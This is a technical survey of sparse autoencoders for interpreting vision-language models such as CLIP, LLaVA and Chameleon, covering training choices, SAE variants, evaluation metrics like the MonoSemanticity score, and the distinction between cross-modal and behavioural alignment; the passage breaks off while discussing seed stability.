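# Sparse autoencoders for interpreting vision-language models and guiding their alignment

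## Vision-language models, sparse autoencoders and two meanings of alignment

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activations of a larger network as a short list of active features. An activation here is a vector of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers that the larger network computes between input and output. People can rarely interpret the individual numbers, but they can often interpret a feature, which may be active for dogs, for example, or for lettering on a sign. Researchers began to use SAEs on language models in 2023 and, from 2024, on vision-language models, which process both images and text. They want to see what such a model represents, to steer it (change its output by changing its activations while it runs), and to pick better training data for it. Many also promise better "alignment", a word with two meanings in this field.

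### Three ways to join images and text

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the best-known contrastive encoder. It consists of an image network and a text network, each ending in a linear map into a shared embedding space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. For a batch of N pairs, the training procedure computes the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) for all N × N combinations of image and caption, then adjusts both networks so that the N true pairs score high and the N² − N false ones score low. Each batch held 32,768 pairs, so each image was compared with 32,767 wrong captions. The team had first tried to predict captions word by word, but found that hard to scale.

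CLIP outputs vectors rather than text, and people use it by comparing those vectors. To classify a photograph, they embed the photograph and the names of the candidate classes, then choose the name whose vector is closest to the photograph's. Even so, image and text vectors lie in separate regions of the space. This separation is called the modality gap.

A multimodal language model answers in words. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced one called LLaVA, which joins CLIP's image encoder to Vicuna, an open language model. A language model turns its input tokens, which are pieces of words, into vectors called word embeddings. LLaVA's projector, originally a single trained matrix, converts each vector from the image encoder into a vector of the same length as a word embedding. These visual tokens are added to the input sequence with the words of the user's question.

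Liu and colleagues trained the model in two stages. They first trained only the projector, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, and then trained the projector and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers. The image encoder stayed frozen throughout, so the language model cannot recover a detail that the encoder has dropped.

The later LLaVA-1.5 replaces the matrix with a two-layer network, as *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes, and takes images 336 pixels wide. Its encoder cuts each image into patches 14 pixels wide, giving a 24-by-24 grid of 576 visual tokens, so a short question about an image has far fewer text tokens than visual ones. In the version that *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes, the projector expands each visual token from 1,024 numbers to 5,120.

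Meta's Chameleon has no projector. According to *MoMa* (Lin, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024), which builds on Chameleon, a learned tokenizer turns a 512 × 512 image into 1,024 discrete tokens, each chosen from a codebook of 8,192 entries. Those entries belong to the same 65,536-item vocabulary as the pieces of words. A single transformer, the standard architecture of language models, learns to predict the next token in a mixed sequence of text and image tokens. This approach is called early fusion. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) stresses that Meta trained Chameleon from scratch on images, text and code together, whereas LLaVA's two halves were trained separately before they were connected.

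The list isn't complete. *SAE-V* (Lou, Li and colleagues, 2025), which trained SAEs on a LLaVA model and on Chameleon, mentions another family, which includes Qwen-VL and MiniGPT-4 and uses a module called a Q-Former to extract the visual representation.

### The residual stream and superposition

Inside a transformer, every token has a vector called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel. It starts as the token's embedding. Each layer reads from it through a linear map, computes something, and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage and colleagues studied text-only models with at most two layers, but the additive structure is part of the transformer architecture, so a visual token in LLaVA's language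 model also has a residual stream.

Rotating the stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour exactly the same. The stream's individual coordinates therefore have no special status, and there is little reason to expect the 417th number, for example, to represent anything.

Neurons inside a layer are more likely to be interpretable, because each passes through its own non-linear function. Some respond to one recognisable thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a vision model that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

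One possible explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which says that the network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions by giving each property its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. A space of n dimensions holds only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. The overlap causes interference, because one active property looks like faint activity in others. This does little harm if each property is rare, since two of them are seldom active at the same time.

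Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed the effect in networks small enough to plot. They gave a network five properties of unequal importance to store in two dimensions. When the properties were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each property was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

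How far this carries over is less certain, and Elhage and colleagues themselves call it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reports what it presents as the first case of superposition in real (text-only) language models, in which early-layer neurons each respond to many different word pairs but together identify a phrase such as "social security". The same paper explains that superposition must produce polysemantic neurons because, when a network represents far more properties than it has neurons, the average neuron has to respond to more than one. Polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition, however, since a network without it would still have them if the directions representing its properties did not line up with individual neurons.

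### The basic sparse autoencoder

If an activation is a sum of a few directions from a large, overlapping set, the task is to find that set from many activations. Mathematicians and neuroscientists knew this problem as sparse coding or sparse dictionary learning long before language models existed. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trace it to work by Olshausen and Field in 1997, and credit Yun and colleagues with applying it to a language model in 2021. Their own SAEs, trained on two small text-only models, produced features that scored as more interpretable than neurons or principal components, though the advantage shrank towards the last layers. In October 2023, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues reported similar work on a one-layer transformer in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They found more than 4,000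 features in a layer of 512 neurons, according to Anthropic's summary page, also titled *Towards monosemanticity*.

Call the activation h. The encoder computes one number for each feature:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b)

Here W_enc is a trained matrix, b is a trained vector of biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is the activation of one feature, and a feature with a zero entry is off. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up decoder directions d₁, d₂ and so on, each multiplied by its feature's activation:

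ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

(Many versions also add a constant vector.) Training minimises a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 norm of z (the sum of its entries) times a constant λ that sets the weight given to sparsity. Neither term refers to human concepts, and the data are unlabeled. Cunningham and colleagues also hold each decoder direction at length 1. Otherwise, the network could halve the penalty by doubling every direction and halving every activation, without becoming any sparser.

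A two-dimensional example shows the effect of the L1 penalty. Suppose the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation vector is (1.2, 1.6). The first two features can reconstruct it together, with activations 1.2 and 1.6 and an L1 norm of 2.8. The third can reconstruct it alone, with activation 2 and an L1 norm of 2. Both reconstructions are exact, so for any positive λ the loss is lower with only the third feature active.

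The same numbers bring out three weaknesses.

- **Shrinkage.** With λ at 0.1, the loss for the third feature alone is lowest at an activation of 1.95, slightly below the true value of 2, because a little error costs less than the last bit of penalty. TopK variants avoid this by keeping a fixed number of the largest activations and dropping the L1 term.
- **A one-step encoder.** Classical sparse coding searches for the best combination for each input, while an SAE has one matrix multiplication to get there. If the encoder simply measures h against each direction, all three features come on, at 1.2, 1.6 and 2, and the reconstruction is twice too large. Biases of −1.2 and −1.6 would silence the first two. But then the input (1, 0), which is purely the first direction, leaves the first feature off and switches the third on at 0.6.
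- **Cheap is not the same as true.** Perhaps (1.2, 1.6) came from a photograph with two independent things in it, a dog and a ball. The loss still favours a single "dog with ball" feature if the dictionary has one.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, most of them on text, makes the last point in general terms: optimizing for reconstruction and sparsity does not guarantee recovering the structure that is really there. Matryoshka variants, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones, are one attempt to impose more structure.

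Three numbers describe how well an SAE does its job. L0 is the number of features that are on for a given token, usually averaged over many tokens. In the example, it is 2 for the first solution and 1 for the second. Explained variance is 1 minus the ratio of the total squared reconstruction error to the total squared distance of the activations from their mean. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the SAE does no better than always returning the mean. A larger λ usually lowers both L0 and explained variance, so greater sparsity usually comes with worse reconstruction. The third number is the count of dead features, which never or almost never turn on and so waste part of the dictionary. The cut-off for calling a feature dead is a convention; Lou and colleagues use a threshold of 0.0001 over a window of 1,000.

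L0, the number of active features, can quickly reveal that an SAE has failed. When Lou and colleagues ran an SAE trained only on text on Chameleon-7B with images in the input, an average of 24,757.6 features were active. An SAE trained on both images and text averaged 50.1. They attributed the failure to image tokens, which were absent from the first SAE's training data.

Good scores on all three numbers do not show that the features are meaningful. Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish four questions: whether the SAE recovers the structure it is meant to find, whether a feature's description predicts when the feature activates, whether the model itself computes with that feature, and whether the feature is useful for some task. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the next. For instance, a feature can be useful for steering even if the explanation of what it does inside the model is wrong.

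### Two meanings of alignment

Cross-modal alignment is agreement between a model's representations of images and of text. For example, the vector for a photograph of a pill bottle lies close to the vector for the words "a pill bottle". Behavioural alignment is agreement between what a model does and what people want it to do. A model can have the first without the second, for example if it matches the photograph to the words perfectly but then recommends a dangerous dose.

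Liu and colleagues use "alignment" in both senses in one paper. They want an assistant "aligned with human intent", and they also call LLaVA's first training stage "feature alignment". That stage fits image vectors to the language model's word embeddings without using human judgements of good or bad answers.

Preference training uses such judgements, most often through direct preference optimization (DPO). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for text-only models. The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, labelled with the one people preferred. DPO trains the model to give the preferred answer more probability and the rejected one less, relative to a reference copy of the model. It uses a simple classification loss and needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *PEA-DPO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026)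 explains that for multimodal models, developers usually attach an image to each pair and apply the same loss.

Alignment of the first kind can track human preferences without showing alignment of the second kind. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) compared pairs of images generated from the same prompt, where people had marked the one they preferred. The preferred images aligned more strongly with their captions across every pair of vision and language models tested. This result concerns how well an image fits a caption, and involved no model behavior that people could approve of or object to.

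Cross-modal alignment is an unreliable guide even to ability. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) measured how closely language models' representations agree with those of DINOv3, a vision model. Closer agreement correlated with higher scores on MMLU and ARC, two tests of knowledge, but not significantly with scores on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. *Concept Alignment* (2024) probably gives the most generous reading of the link between cross-modal alignment and alignment with human values, but it argues only that people and AI systems must share concepts before they can share values.

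The two senses are hardest to keep apart in *SAE-V*. Lou and colleagues use SAE features to score the cross-modal alignment of each example in a preference dataset, meaning how well its image and text agree. They then run DPO on the highest-scoring examples, which aims at behavioural alignment, and test the resulting models on LLaVA-Bench, which grades answers to questions about images. Across these models, average image-text similarity and benchmark score correlated at 0.84. This correlation is a reason to consider the filter for choosing data, but it is not evidence that closer agreement between image and text makes a model behave as people want. Lou and colleagues concede that they have no full theory of why the two go together.

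## Where the autoencoder is attached and how it is trained

To train an SAE, researchers choose a place inside the larger model, run a dataset through the model and record the activation vectors there. They then train the SAE to reconstruct those vectors, keeping the larger model frozen, and set aside the features that never activate. Both the place and the dataset limit what the features can show.

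### From photographs to a dictionary

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) documents the whole procedure. Its SAE, PatchSAE, works on a CLIP image encoder, a transformer that cuts each image into a 14-by-14 grid of patches. Each patch has a token with its own residual stream, and one more token, called CLS (for "class"), collects information about the whole image. Lim and colleagues ran ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, through the encoder and took the vectors for all 197 tokens per image after the 11th of its 12 layers. Each vector has 768 numbers, and PatchSAE has 49,152 features, which gives a ratio of 64, known as the expansion factor. It is otherwise a basic SAE with a ReLU encoder and an L1 penalty.

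The storage needed depends on which vectors one records. One CLS vector of 1,024 numbers for each of the roughly 1.2 million photographs in ImageNet's training set takes about 5 gigabytes, at four bytes per number. All 197 vectors per photograph from the encoder that Lim and colleagues used would take over 700 gigabytes. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, computed CLS vectors in advance and trained on a single GPU. For multimodal language models, Lou and colleagues held only 64 batches in a buffer for Chameleon and 32 for LLaVA-NeXT, whose image input needs more GPU memory.

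The number of dead features varies widely. Lou and colleagues gave their SAEs 65,536 features for LLaVA-NeXT and 131,072 for Chameleon. They also tried other sizes, but only about 30,000 features ever activated during training, so more than half of the smaller dictionary and three quarters of the larger one were dead. Pach and colleagues had almost no dead features in a dictionary of 12,288 for CLIP. They report in their preprint that all but 10 activated for at least 16 training images.

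Lim and colleagues used ghost gradients, a technique that sends an extra training signal to features that have stopped activating. Its benefit is hard to see in their comparison on a larger CLIP encoder, where the reconstruction error was 0.0026 with and without it, while the average number of active features rose from 19 to 29.

The choice of layer also affects which features an autoencoder finds. Lim and colleagues trained PatchSAE on four different layers and examined a patch from a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge. After layer 11, the three most active features represented the bridge. After layers 5 and 8 they represented its triangular shape, and after layer 2 they were harder to interpret. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, found a similar progression in DINOv2, an image-only encoder with 40 layers.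 At layer 24, most features activated either for a single ImageNet class or for many dissimilar ones. At layer 36, 90 features each covered every class in some broader group, such as whales or woodwind instruments. Earlier layers are presumably better for finding textures or edges.

### What each attachment point can show

An SAE on the CLS token receives one vector per image, so its features describe the image as a whole. This makes it easy to sort a collection by feature and look at the top images. A feature can indicate that an image contains a dog, but it doesn't directly show where the dog is. Pach and colleagues trained SAEs on this token after layers 11, 17, 22 and 23 of a large CLIP encoder.

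CLIP's final embedding comes one step later, after a linear map shortens the CLS vector from 1,024 numbers to 768. CLIP compares this embedding with caption embeddings, so the same SAE can encode both. That makes it the obvious place to look for features that images and text share. Like the CLS vector, the embedding does not have a separate vector for each image position, and the SAE cannot recover anything the linear map discarded.

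Because patch tokens keep their positions in the image, PatchSAE can give every feature a separate activation for each patch, and Lim and colleagues overlay these activations on the image as a mask. In two pictures of hens in different styles, the same feature was active over the hen. By the point where the autoencoder is attached, attention has mixed information between patches for 11 layers. A mask therefore shows which tokens carry the feature's information, and it may not match the outline of the object.

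Lim and colleagues describe a whole image by counting, for each feature, the patches on which its activation exceeds 0.2. They sum these counts over all the images in a class or dataset. A feature that exceeds the threshold on 30 patches scores 30 however strongly it activates, so the count favours large objects and backgrounds over small details.

Patch tokens also take more features to describe. With the same λ on the same encoder, an SAE trained only on CLS tokens averaged 25 active features per token, while one trained on all tokens averaged 149. The gap may partly reflect differences in vector size, since the same λ has a stronger effect on smaller vectors.

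LLaVA receives patch tokens from CLIP, so an SAE trained on the CLS token is of little use for changing LLaVA's visual input. For experiments that change this input, Pach and colleagues trained a separate SAE on two randomly chosen tokens per image from layer 22. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also trains on a random sample of patches. Neighbouring patches tend to look alike, so a sample probably loses less variety than its size suggests.

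All of these SAEs are attached to the image encoder. To study how a multimodal language model uses an image to answer a question, researchers attach the SAE to the language model's residual stream, where visual and text tokens pass through the same layers. *Line of Sight* (2025) trains five SAEs with an L1 penalty, on layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 of one such model, using ShareGPT4V, a set of 1.2 million captioned images. *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses layer 21 of the 36 in Qwen3-VL-8B's language model and trains on synthetic data. In this setup, one dictionary has to cover words, pieces of images, and text tokens that have already absorbed information from the image. Visual tokens will also dominate the training data unless the text is long.

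### TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka

The weight of the L1 penalty, λ, controls sparsity only indirectly, so anyone who wants 20 active features has to search for the λ that produces them. In one of Lim and colleagues' trials, λ = 0.00008 gave 29 active features per image and a value ten times larger gave fewer than 6. With λ at zero, 17,571 features were active and the reconstruction error vanished.

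A TopK SAE sets the number directly:

z = TopK(W_enc(h − b))

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ + b

Here b is a trained vector that the SAE subtracts before encoding and adds back afterwards. TopK sets all but the k largest entries to zero. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) uses this design with k = 64 on five vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into robot movements. It also makes the encoder matrix the transpose of the decoder matrix, so the encoder compares the input with each feature's decoder direction.

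The earlier two-dimensional dictionary, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), illustrates the advantage of TopK when b is zero and k is 1. The input (1.2, 1.6) scores 1.2, 1.6 and 2 against the three directions. TopK keeps only the 2, without shrinking it, and so reconstructs the input exactly. The input (1, 0), which the ReLU encoder with biases got wrong, scores 1, 0 and 0.6. TopK keeps the first feature and again reconstructs the input exactly.

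The one-step encoder can still choose the wrong features. The input (1, 1) is the sum of the first two directions, but its scores on the three features are 1, 1 and 1.4. With k = 2, TopK keeps the third feature and one of the first two, so the reconstruction is (1.84, 1.12) or (0.84, 2.12) instead of (1, 1).

A fixed K also gives a photograph of a blank wall as many active features as one of a crowded street. BatchTopK instead applies the limit to a whole batch, keeping the B × K largest activations across all B inputs. Suppose the wall's three largest activations are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the street's are 2.0, 1.5 and 0.9. With K = 2, ordinary TopK keeps two for each photograph, while BatchTopK keeps the four largest of the six, three from the street and one from the wall.

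If active features were still selected across a whole batch after training, an image's features would depend on the other images in its batch. Pach and colleagues instead give each feature a fixed threshold, which they estimate by averaging the feature's smallest positive activation over several batches. The average number of active features can then differ a little from K. With K set to 20, it ranged from 19.2 to 25.1 across their SAEs.

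Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, change the reconstruction term and can use any of these activation functions. Write ĥ⁽ᵐ⁾ for the reconstruction that uses only the first m features. The reconstruction loss becomes a sum over several values of m:

‖h − ĥ⁽ᵐ¹⁾‖ + ‖h − ĥ⁽ᵐ²⁾‖ + … + ‖h − ĥ⁽ⁿ⁾‖

Pach and colleagues use four sizes, which are 48, 144, 336 and 768 for a dictionary of 768 features. The first 48 features have to reconstruct every image passably on their own, which favours properties that many images share. Later features can represent rarer details.

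In the preprint, Pach and colleagues tested whether this produces a hierarchy that people would recognise. They trained a Matryoshka SAE on iNaturalist, a set of species photographs, and matched its five nested sizes to the number of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families. For each feature, they took the 16 most activating images and measured how far down the tree of life their common ancestors lay. The average depths for the five groups of features were 3.33, 2.92, 3.85, 3.86 and 4.06. Later groups are more specific on the whole, but the match with taxonomy is loose because the first two are in the wrong order and the range is narrow.

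### Sparsity against reconstruction

Pach and colleagues used Matryoshka SAEs to measure how sparsity affects reconstruction of CLIP's final embedding. Explained variance was 31.3% at K = 1, 60.6% at K = 10, 66.8% at K = 20 and 74.9% at K = 50. But a smaller K gave higher scores on their MonoSemanticity metric, which measures how similar the images that activate a feature are, so they chose K = 20 as a compromise.

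The size of the dictionary behind these figures is uncertain. The preprint's table gives an expansion factor of 16, but another table lists its K = 20 value, 66.8%, under an expansion factor of 1 and gives 77.6% for a factor of 16. The trend with K is clear either way, but 66.8% probably understates what 20 features from a wide dictionary can do.

Widening the autoencoder helps only modestly, and only at some attachment points. With BatchTopK at K = 20, going from 768 features to 49,152 raised explained variance on the final embedding from 70.1% to 79.1%. At layer 11, the same 64-fold increase lowered it slightly, from 74.7% to 73.5%. The Matryoshka loss reduced explained variance on the final embedding by 3.3 points at the smallest width and 0.9 at the largest.

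Olson and colleagues compared ReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs on CLIP, DINOv2 and ResNet, an older image classifier. Gated SAEs compute whether a feature is on separately from how strongly it is on. The researchers varied the sparsity and used expansion factors of 8, 16 and 32. TopK did well at reconstructing images unlike those in the training set, but the type of SAE had little effect on how accurately a simple classifier could label images from the features.

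### Training data and the model's architecture

Training data can matter far more than the SAE variant. Lou and colleagues drew 100,000 training samples from the Pile, a large text collection, and 100,000 from Obelics, a collection of web documents in which images and text alternate. They trained one SAE on each and compared them on LLaVA-NeXT-7B, Chameleon-7B and Anole-7B, a variant of Chameleon that can also generate images. These are the average numbers of active features:

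| Model | SAE trained on text | SAE trained on images and text |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 94.5 | 192.5 |
| Chameleon-7B | 24,757.6 | 50.1 |
| Anole-7B | 62.1 | 50.1 |

On Chameleon, the text-trained SAE activated almost a fifth of its dictionary. On both Chameleon and Anole, its reconstructions were worse than setting all activations to zero. Its L0 on Anole still looked healthy, at an average of 62.1 active features, so L0 alone is not enough to judge an SAE.

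Lou and colleagues attribute the Chameleon figure to unfamiliar image tokens, but that can hardly be the full explanation, since the text-trained SAE was not trained on Anole's image tokens either.

On LLaVA-NeXT, the SAE trained on images and text reconstructs better than the text-trained SAE but uses about twice as many features. Lou and colleagues suggest that the visual tokens account for the extra features. They do not report that the text-trained SAE fell below the zero baseline on this model.

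The difference between the models is consistent with how they were built. LLaVA-NeXT's projector adapts visual tokens to Mistral-7B, which began as a text-only model, so a dictionary learned from text has some chance of working for them too. Some researchers retrain the projector to improve the fit. Chameleon had no text-only stage, so nothing forced its image tokens into directions that text already used.

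Another comparison by Lou and colleagues supports this account. An SAE trained on Mistral-7B and one trained on LLaVA-NeXT with the Pile had nearly the same reconstruction loss on every task, as would be expected if visual training had left the text representations largely unchanged.

The architectures are hard to compare directly, though, because Lou and colleagues attached the SAEs at layer 16 in LLaVA-NeXT and at layer 8 in Chameleon and Anole, with dictionaries of different sizes. The datasets may also differ in more than the presence of images. The SAE trained on Obelics had 38.3% of the text-trained SAE's reconstruction loss on multimodal models, but it also had only 50.6% on text-only models, where the advantage is hard to attribute to images in the training data.

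### Published SAEs and larger collections

Training an SAE takes a lot of computing power (Lou and colleagues used eight A800 GPUs), so published ones are valuable. Lim and colleagues have released PatchSAE's weights and code, along with an interactive demo. Lou and colleagues have promised to release their code and trained SAEs under a non-commercial licence. Pach and colleagues have published their code and the data from their user study.

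Some projects now train hundreds of SAEs. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* reports more than 520, with between 72 and 146 for each of its five robot models and, in most cases, several per layer. Each SAE has four or eight times as many features as its input vector has dimensions, a smaller expansion than PatchSAE's factor of 64.

An SAE sometimes works on a model closely related to the one it was trained on. Lim and colleagues used PatchSAE without retraining it on MaPLe, a version of CLIP that adds trained tokens to the input and keeps the original weights fixed. They got consistent results when they repeated their tests with an SAE trained on MaPLe itself. Lou and colleagues' image-and-text SAE for LLaVA-NeXT also worked on Mistral-7B.

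### What the reconstruction leaves out

Pach and colleagues' best SAE for the final embedding has 49,152 features and still leaves 20.9% of the variance unexplained. Some of that variance may be noise, and some may come from concepts too rare to get their own feature or from properties spread over so many directions that 20 features can't express them. Explained variance does not distinguish these cases. It also does not measure importance, because a direction with little variance can still determine an answer.

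One can test the loss by putting the reconstruction back into the model. When Lim and colleagues replaced CLIP's layer-11 activations with PatchSAE's reconstruction, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 68.25% to 64.82%. With every feature off, accuracy was 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. So the features carry most of what CLIP needs for this task, though this test is lenient because PatchSAE was also trained on ImageNet.

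Olson and colleagues' results suggest that the loss of accuracy can be larger on images unlike the training photographs. They trained one classifier on DINOv2's embeddings and another on the SAE features of those embeddings, using ImageNet photographs for both the SAE and the classifiers. The classifier trained on SAE features was slightly more accurate on new ImageNet photographs (83.84% against 83.23%), but much less accurate on paintings, cartoons and sculptures of the same kinds of object (66.31% against 75.15%). Using SAE features also lowered accuracy on these artistic images for CLIP and ResNet, though by less.

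The part of each token that the SAE fails to reconstruct also affects experiments that edit features. Pach and colleagues pass the reconstructed tokens on to LLaVA, so besides the intended change, LLaVA loses this part of every token. A common remedy is to add the error, h − ĥ, back after editing the features. The model then behaves exactly as before if no features are edited, but it still uses information that no feature describes. Even if an SAE has no active feature for a concept, the error may still contain it.

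## Whether a feature stands for one thing

A feature is monosemantic if it responds to only one concept. Low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee this, and people can't practically check a dictionary of 49,152 features by looking at the images that activate each one most. Pach and colleagues proposed an automated check, the MonoSemanticity score, which measures how similar the images that activate a feature are to one another.

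### The MonoSemanticity score

The calculation needs a large set of images that the SAE has not seen and a second network to judge how alike they are. Pach and colleagues used ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs and, as the judge, DINOv2. For images n and m, the similarity sₙₘ is the cosine similarity of their DINOv2 vectors. Rescaling the feature's activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1 gives a value aₙ for each image. The score is

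MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

where both sums run over all pairs of different images.

Suppose a feature's rescaled activations on four images are 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0. The first two images have a similarity of 0.9, the first and third 0.3, and the second and third 0.2. These pairs have weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, which add up to 1.7. The weighted similarities are 0.72, 0.15 and 0.08, which add up to 0.95, so the score is 0.95/1.7 = 0.56. The fourth image doesn't affect the score because every pair that includes it has a weight of zero. The score is higher than the plain average of the three similarities, 0.47, because the two images that activate the feature most are also the most alike.

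To test whether people agree with the score, Pach and colleagues gave 1,000 questions to 71 crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk. Each question showed the 16 images that most strongly activated each of two units (SAE features or neurons) and asked, "Which set of images looks more similar and focused on the same thing?" Three people answered each question, and the majority chose the unit with the higher score in 82.8% of cases. Agreement was close to chance, at 56.6%, when the scores differed by less than 0.1, and rose steadily to 100% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9.

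The overall agreement figure depends on which pairs of features are compared. The researchers spread the pairs roughly evenly over the range of score differences, but two features drawn at random from one of these SAEs would usually differ by less than 0.3. For such pairs, agreement ranged from 56.6% to about 71%. The score can separate a very coherent feature from an incoherent one, but it is a poor guide when two features have similar scores.

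### Neurons, typical features and the best feature

Pach and colleagues scored SAEs at four layers of CLIP's image encoder and on its final embedding. At all five places, the best of CLIP's own neurons scored 0.01, while the best feature of each Matryoshka SAE (the kind with nested dictionaries) scored 0.82 or more. This was true even of SAEs with no more features than the layer had neurons, so the improvement can't come only from a larger dictionary. At that width, about 90% of the features on the final embedding scored higher than the neurons.

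The score exaggerates the contrast, though, because neurons' activations are rarely zero. For example, a neuron tested on 1,000 photographs might have a rescaled activation of 1 on ten photographs of parrots and about 0.4 on all the others. If the parrot photographs have a similarity of 0.9 to one another and every other pair has a similarity of 0.01, the neuron scores only 0.01, because there are 45 pairs of parrot photographs and almost half a million other pairs. If its weaker activations were all zero, it would score 0.9 with the same top images.

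CLIP's neurons seem to be in this position. Their average score is 0.0135 at every layer, with a standard deviation of at most 0.0004. That average is probably close to the average similarity of two random photographs, so a feature doesn't need a high score to beat them. There is still evidence that CLIP's neurons aren't monosemantic. One of the examples in the paper responds to objects ranging from cellphones to rulers, and the results of the user study, which included neurons and showed only top images, mostly agreed with the score. But some of the gap between 0.01 and 0.82 is due to sparsity alone.

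The best feature also says little about the typical one. These are the scores of Matryoshka SAEs on CLIP's final embedding:

| Features in the dictionary | Best score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| 3,072 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| 12,288 | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| 49,152 | 1.00 | 0.13 |

The largest dictionary has the highest-scoring feature but the lowest average score. A larger dictionary has more chances to produce extreme scores, and some of these probably come from features that are active on very few test images. Its lowest score, −0.12, is possible only if the feature is active on the equivalent of nine images or fewer, because a large set of vectors cannot all point away from one another. At the other extreme, a feature that is active on only two near-identical photographs would score close to 1, which is little evidence of a clean concept. Still, the number of features above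 any given score grows with the dictionary, so a wider SAE offers more coherent features, although users have to search for them.

### What the judge of similarity rewards

The scores depend on which network measures similarity. With a small CLIP encoder in place of DINOv2, the average neuron scores 0.48 instead of 0.01, and the average feature of the 3,072-feature SAE scores 0.62 instead of 0.23. A score of 0.6 is therefore high with DINOv2 but about average for this SAE with CLIP. The ranking depends less on the encoder, since agreement with human judgments was almost the same with either one.

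This makes scores for images and text hard to compare. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) applies the score inside a vision-language model and reports 0.492 for vision and 0.869 for language at layer 15. The paper concludes that SAEs have more difficulty learning monosemantic concepts from images, and attributes this to the standard practice of treating each image patch as an independent token. That may well be right, since a patch of brown fur could belong to many animals. But part of the gap could come from the score itself, unless random pairs of images and random pairs of texts have the same baseline.

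The score also favours narrow concepts over broad ones. A feature for all striped things has a single meaning, but it would score low because DINOv2 gives zebras, deckchairs and barcodes quite different embeddings. The Matryoshka SAE that Pach and colleagues trained on photographs of species shows this effect. Its five nested groups of features averaged 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.16 and 0.24, from first to last. The first groups have to cover many species, and a low score doesn't show whether a feature stands for several unrelated things or one general thing.

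Very sparse SAEs benefit from the same preference. With one active feature per image (K = 1), the average score was 0.37, compared with 0.07 for K = 50. An SAE with K = 1 in effect sorts images into groups, and a group of similar images scores well. But it can't represent a photograph as a combination of a dog, a beach and evening light, and representing such combinations was the reason for using a dictionary.

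Olson and colleagues used a measure called coverage, which allows a feature to be broad. They took the ImageNet classes that activate a feature and found the smallest category in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings, that contains them all. Coverage is the share of that category's ImageNet classes that activate the feature. If a category has eight classes and the feature responds to six, coverage is 0.75. A feature for all whales can score 1 even though orcas and grey whales look different. But a single stray class can ruin the score. If the whale feature also responds to violins, the smallest category containing all its classes becomes enormous.

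Neither the MonoSemanticity score nor the user study tests whether the model uses the concept. The score is computed from a feature's activations and a second network's outputs for the images, so it would be the same if every later layer ignored the feature. In the user study, people judged only whether the images looked alike. A feature can also respond to a narrower concept than the one it affects in the output. Increasing the activation of a feature that responded to golden retrievers made LLaVA write about dogs of any kind.

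### Training again with a different random seed

An SAE starts from random weights. If it finds concepts that the model really has, a second SAE with different starting weights ought to find them too. The best-known test of this is text-only. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They then matched the features of the two SAEs one-to-one to maximize total similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

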